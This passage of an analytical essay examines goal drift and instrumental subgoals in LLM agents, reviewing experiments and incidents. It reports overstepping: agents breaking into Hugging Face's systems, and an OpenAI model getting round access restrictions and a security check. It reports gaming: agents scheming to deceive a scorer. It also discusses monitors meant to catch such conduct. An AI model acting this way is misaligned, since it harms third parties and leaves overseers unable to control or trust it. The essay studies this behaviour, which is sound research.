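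Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency department in which agents had to put insured patients first, while deaths in the queue and messages from administrators put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned goal, and they generally recovered better from inherited transcripts than they had in the fund simulation. A high drift score means that an agent has departed from its instructions, which isn't always bad, since an agent that drifted here would have treated patients by medical need.

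These experiments show that an agent can resist drift in its own runs and still adopt it from another agent's transcript. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the scores may not hold for agents in use in late 2026.

### Reminders and replanning

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that reminders of the goal reduced drift in long conversations, and that drift levelled off even without them. In Ruth's case, levelling off above zero would suggest a lasting attachment to boxes. The same inference doesn't work for a model with fixed weights, because it isn't gradually learning that the behaviour is useless. *Drift No More?* explains the levelling off as a balance that random variation keeps above zero.

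A reminder that only names the goal may not be enough, because the agents that kept their old environmental stocks could already name it. The instructions that worked for GPT-5-mini stated what the goal implied for those stocks, so the model had less to work out itself.

The next message may also undo a reminder. When Menon and colleagues had a user contradict the developer's instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer in every run, while the Gemini models consistently followed the user. A model's tendency to follow the developer didn't reliably predict its resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B, for example, was third best at following the developer but often drifted when it inherited a transcript.

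In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), an agent writes a list of subgoals, and a language model judges whether it has achieved each one. If the agent fails, it either repairs the plan from the last subgoal it achieved or writes a new one. This check only tests whether the agent achieved each subgoal, so it can miss a subgoal that no longer serves the original goal.

The design in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025) is closer to re-derivation. When the agent fails at a subgoal, a language model evaluates whether that subgoal matters to the task, and the agent skips it if not. This check runs only after a failure, so it misses useless subgoals that the agent completes.

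*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes a separate planner that stores a list of subgoals and replaces it when the plan's "staleness" score reaches a threshold. The score is a weighted sum of how much time has passed, how far the agent has moved, and how much nearby objects and hazards have changed. A fire in the hardware shop would raise Ruth's score quickly, but the cancelled purchase would not, because the shop itself hasn't changed. Elapsed time might eventually trigger a new plan, but that plan would leave out the boxes only if the planner's input included the cancellation.

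*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) proposes searching backwards through an agent's steps for a stretch that served its goal. This suits an agent that has drifted from its goal, but it could mislead one whose circumstances have changed. Ruth's earlier purchases, for example, were sensible when she made them, but returning to that pattern would mean buying more boxes.

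Dividing a task between agents can create a similar problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a verifier, an agent that checks other agents' answers. It accepts only answers that are beyond doubt and keeps sending good ones back, until a task that was going well fails. The verifier may never have valued checking as a means of finishing the task, since its developers made checking its job. Telling it what the checking is for might help, but it would also need permission to accept an answer that is good enough.

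These designs check for success, failure or change because those are easier to detect than a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose. A planner would need the supergoal, the reason for each subgoal and current facts about whether that reason still holds to catch stale subgoals reliably. A separate planner could work from these without reading the long transcript, so it would have less old behaviour to copy.

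### Tendencies that come from training

Some apparent drift comes from values the model already had. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to break an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than one that supported them. Code comments that appealed to such a value could lead an agent to disregard its developer's instructions, and violations tended to increase over time. The violations therefore seem to depend on both the weights and the context, with text in the transcript repeatedly triggering a tendency that training produced. The study did little to isolate causes, and it did not test whether the agents valued security as a means or as an end.

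A trained model might also tend to acquire useful means, such as resources or access, whatever its task. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (*Instrumental Choices*, 2026) tested whether agents would disobey instructions in order to acquire such means in realistic, low-stakes computer tasks. In 1,680 runs with ten models, agents rarely did so, but most of the models did at least once. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases, and three tasks for 84.9 per cent. A general drive for resources would probably have produced cases more evenly across models and tasks.

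The researchers also varied how useful the forbidden behaviour was, which comes close to a devaluation test. But they tested whether agents would adopt a means in the first place, not whether agents would keep seeking it after it stopped being useful.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies a related measure to successive versions of the language model OLMo-3 saved during reinforcement learning. It treats the pursuit of means such as resources and self-preservation as dependent on the goal, since they help with some goals more than others. AI judges rate each response from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off for counting it as instrumental. A rising score would show that training had made the model more inclined to propose such means, but not that the model had begun to value them for themselves.

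### The attack on Hugging Face

Incidents outside planned experiments can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but they are weaker evidence about motive than experiments that remove possible reasons for the behaviour one at a time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

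Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and submit a secret code, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

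The agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up their main message board. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flags by the wrong method, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked in order to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues judged that this was the main reason for the attack, since the agents hoped to find useful information in Hugging Face's data.

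As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were wrong about the scorer, which did not read transcripts. They could have got a perfect score without the attack by submitting the flags they already had. This fits the first explanation for Ruth's boxes. With that mistaken belief, the agents would have arrived at the same plan each time they worked out how to get a good score.

An AI model classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

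| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

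The agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials may be a case of a means becoming an end, because such access is useful for many purposes and the agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help. But an agent with an impossible task and plenty of time left may reasonably explore something with only a small chance of helping, as Yudkowsky's AI would with curiosity.

One leading coordinator seems to have treated the attack as a means. Hoping that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test, it assigned other agents to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Another agent prepared a risky experiment to learn about the scorer, estimated that it was more likely to spoil the submission than to help, and removed it minutes before submitting. A causal goal system would make both changes for the same reasons.

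Other agents seemed to put cooperation above their own tasks. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so the group could learn something. Cooperation had begun as a way to pass, so it looks as if it had become an end in itself, but other explanations are possible. Several of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they gave up little by volunteering, and others came under pressure to keep a promise. A researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. If so, the agents may have been inclined to help from the start, and their motives may not have changed during the incident.

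Subgoals also persisted through the notes that agents left for each other. The agent that started the main message board passed its findings to a second agent, which had the same task and much more time, and told it that the scorer was strict. The second agent decided not to repeat some of the first agent's checks and organised hundreds of agents to find ways of deceiving the scorer. A reminder to get a good score would not have helped, because the mistake was in the belief about the scorer that the second agent had inherited.

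The score may be the best candidate for a means that displaced its end. OpenAI wanted scores to measure hacking ability, and a score gained by cheating doesn't measure it. The agents knew their instructions required the intended method but pursued the score by other methods. This resembles the manager who treats survey results as customer satisfaction. But the records don't show that these agents ever cared about an honest measurement, so the score could have been their aim from the start.

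The records cannot settle these questions about motive. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and the investigators could not run new tests on the main model involved. They relied heavily on other AI agents to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully.

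Many agents also stopped running suddenly on 12 July, probably because of an outside process, so nobody could observe whether they would have lost interest in Hugging Face after learning how the scorer worked. The most informative experiment would have been to convince some of them that the scorer did not read transcripts. If they then submitted their flags and left, they would have wanted access only as a means, whereas staying would have needed another explanation.

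### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, involving an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told it to post the results of a research task only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour getting round restrictions on outside access and submitted its results on GitHub.

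Submitting on GitHub was a normal step towards completing the benchmark, but OpenAI's instruction had made it unwanted. The model may have lost track of the instruction, or it may have treated the benchmark's rules as part of its goal. Its persistence doesn't show which explanation is right, since an agent will also work hard at a step it mistakenly thinks its user wants.

OpenAI offers some evidence that forgetting contributes to such behaviour. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. If the model had come to value the unwanted steps for their own sake, better memory alone would probably have helped less. But OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement and also changed the model and its safeguards in other ways, so outsiders can't judge how much of the problem forgetting caused.

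Not every case involved a forgotten instruction. In another, the model took deliberate steps to avoid a security check and said so, both to the user and in its reasoning. In a third, the model noticed that an expected resource was missing and began exploring other machines without a good reason. It may have kept searching after the search no longer served its purpose, or it may have guessed poorly about where to look.

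OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the overall result is not. Yudkowsky had worried about harm from many small decisions for the same reason. But the monitor checks for broken constraints, so it could miss an agent that kept pursuing a harmless subgoal that no longer served a purpose.

### Does the stated reason govern the act?

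Current agents resemble a causal goal system in one respect: they can usually explain how a step is supposed to serve their goal. In Yudkowsky's design for such a system, a step is desirable because the system predicts that it will serve the goal. A language model's explanation is more text in its context, and earlier actions, other people's messages or tendencies from training may influence its next action more than the explanation does.

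An agent can state the right goal and still act against it, as the agents that kept the wrong stocks did. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also wrote that the attack was outside their task, or questioned whether it was ethical, but carried on. Their stated objections rarely changed what they did. In one exception, an agent considering emailing a stranger to ask for access to a dataset consulted the other agents, and dropped the idea after one of them objected on ethical grounds.

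A match between a model's stated goal and its actions is only modest evidence that the stated goal influences those actions. Arike and colleagues found that models which drifted more also named the wrong goal more often. The stated goal could have guided the trades, but a transcript full of earlier profitable trades could also have led the models both to make more of them and to name the wrong goal. The coordinator that lost interest in Hugging Face is somewhat better evidence, because its behaviour seemed to change after the reason for that interest no longer held, but it is a single case with no comparison.

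A controlled test would remove an agent's reason for seeking profit and keep everything else the same. An experimenter could tell agents to minimise emissions and mention that a fund of $5 billion can make large environmental investments, leaving them to decide whether to pursue profit first. Halfway to $5 billion, some agents would learn that those investments were no longer available, while others would receive news of similar length that didn't affect the plan. If the agents were trading for the reasons they stated, only the first group should return to low-emission stocks early.

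*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) intervened inside a model as it wrote a short program with several subgoals, such as counting the words that begin with a vowel. The researchers started one line for the model with a few characters that led off course. The model often completed that line with nonsense, then took up the next subgoal on the following line. The researchers could often read the correct subgoal from certain components of the network even when the model failed to carry it out. In some of these failures, doubling those components' contribution brought the model back on course. In those cases, the subgoal could guide the model's writing, but at its normal strength it had less influence than the characters already on the line.
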